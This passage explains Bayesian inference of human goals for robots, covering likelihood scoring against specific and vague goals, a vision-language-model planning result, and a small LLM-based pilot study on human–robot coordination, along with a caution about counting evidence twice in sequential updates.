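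The same calculation can favour a more specific goal over a vague one. Suppose someone puts a mug on a coaster, keeping it upright. The demonstration fits both the goal "mug on the coaster" and the goal "mug on the coaster, kept upright". If only 2 per cent of the efficient ways to reach the coaster keep the mug upright, the demonstration is 50 times as probable under the specific goal. A language model that only checked whether each goal was consistent with the video would not distinguish between them.

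The method raised the robot's success rate in new scenes by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and by 28 after three, compared with systems in which a vision-language model planned without this scoring. These figures measure how well the robot carried out the task after complete demonstrations, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the method forecasts a goal partway through one. The method fails if the vision-language model never proposes the true goal.

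A language model can also supply the likelihood. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in which people and a robot built a structure from coloured pieces. Each partner knew only how the result should look from their own side. For each view the person might have been given, a language model predicted the person's actions, then judged how well the real actions matched. The robot used those judgements as likelihoods in Bayes' rule. This method avoids solving a separate planning problem for each goal, and it can use what the person says.

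In a study with five people, the teams needed an average of 5.2 steps with goal inference and 6.4 when the robot used the same language models without it. With so few people, this difference could be due to chance. The probability of the person's true goal started at 0.25 and rose on average with each update, but there were only two updates per task, and the study did not test whether the probabilities were calibrated.

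The program could also count evidence twice. The language model judges the person's whole history of actions at every update, so if the program multiplies that judgement by the previous probabilities, it counts the earlier actions again. Suppose each of two actions favours one goal by 3 to 1. The correct odds are 9 to 1, but the program would multiply the 3 to 1 odds from the first action by the model's 9 to 1 judgement of both actions and get 27 to 1. Asking the language model to judge only the newest action, given everything before it, would avoid the problem.
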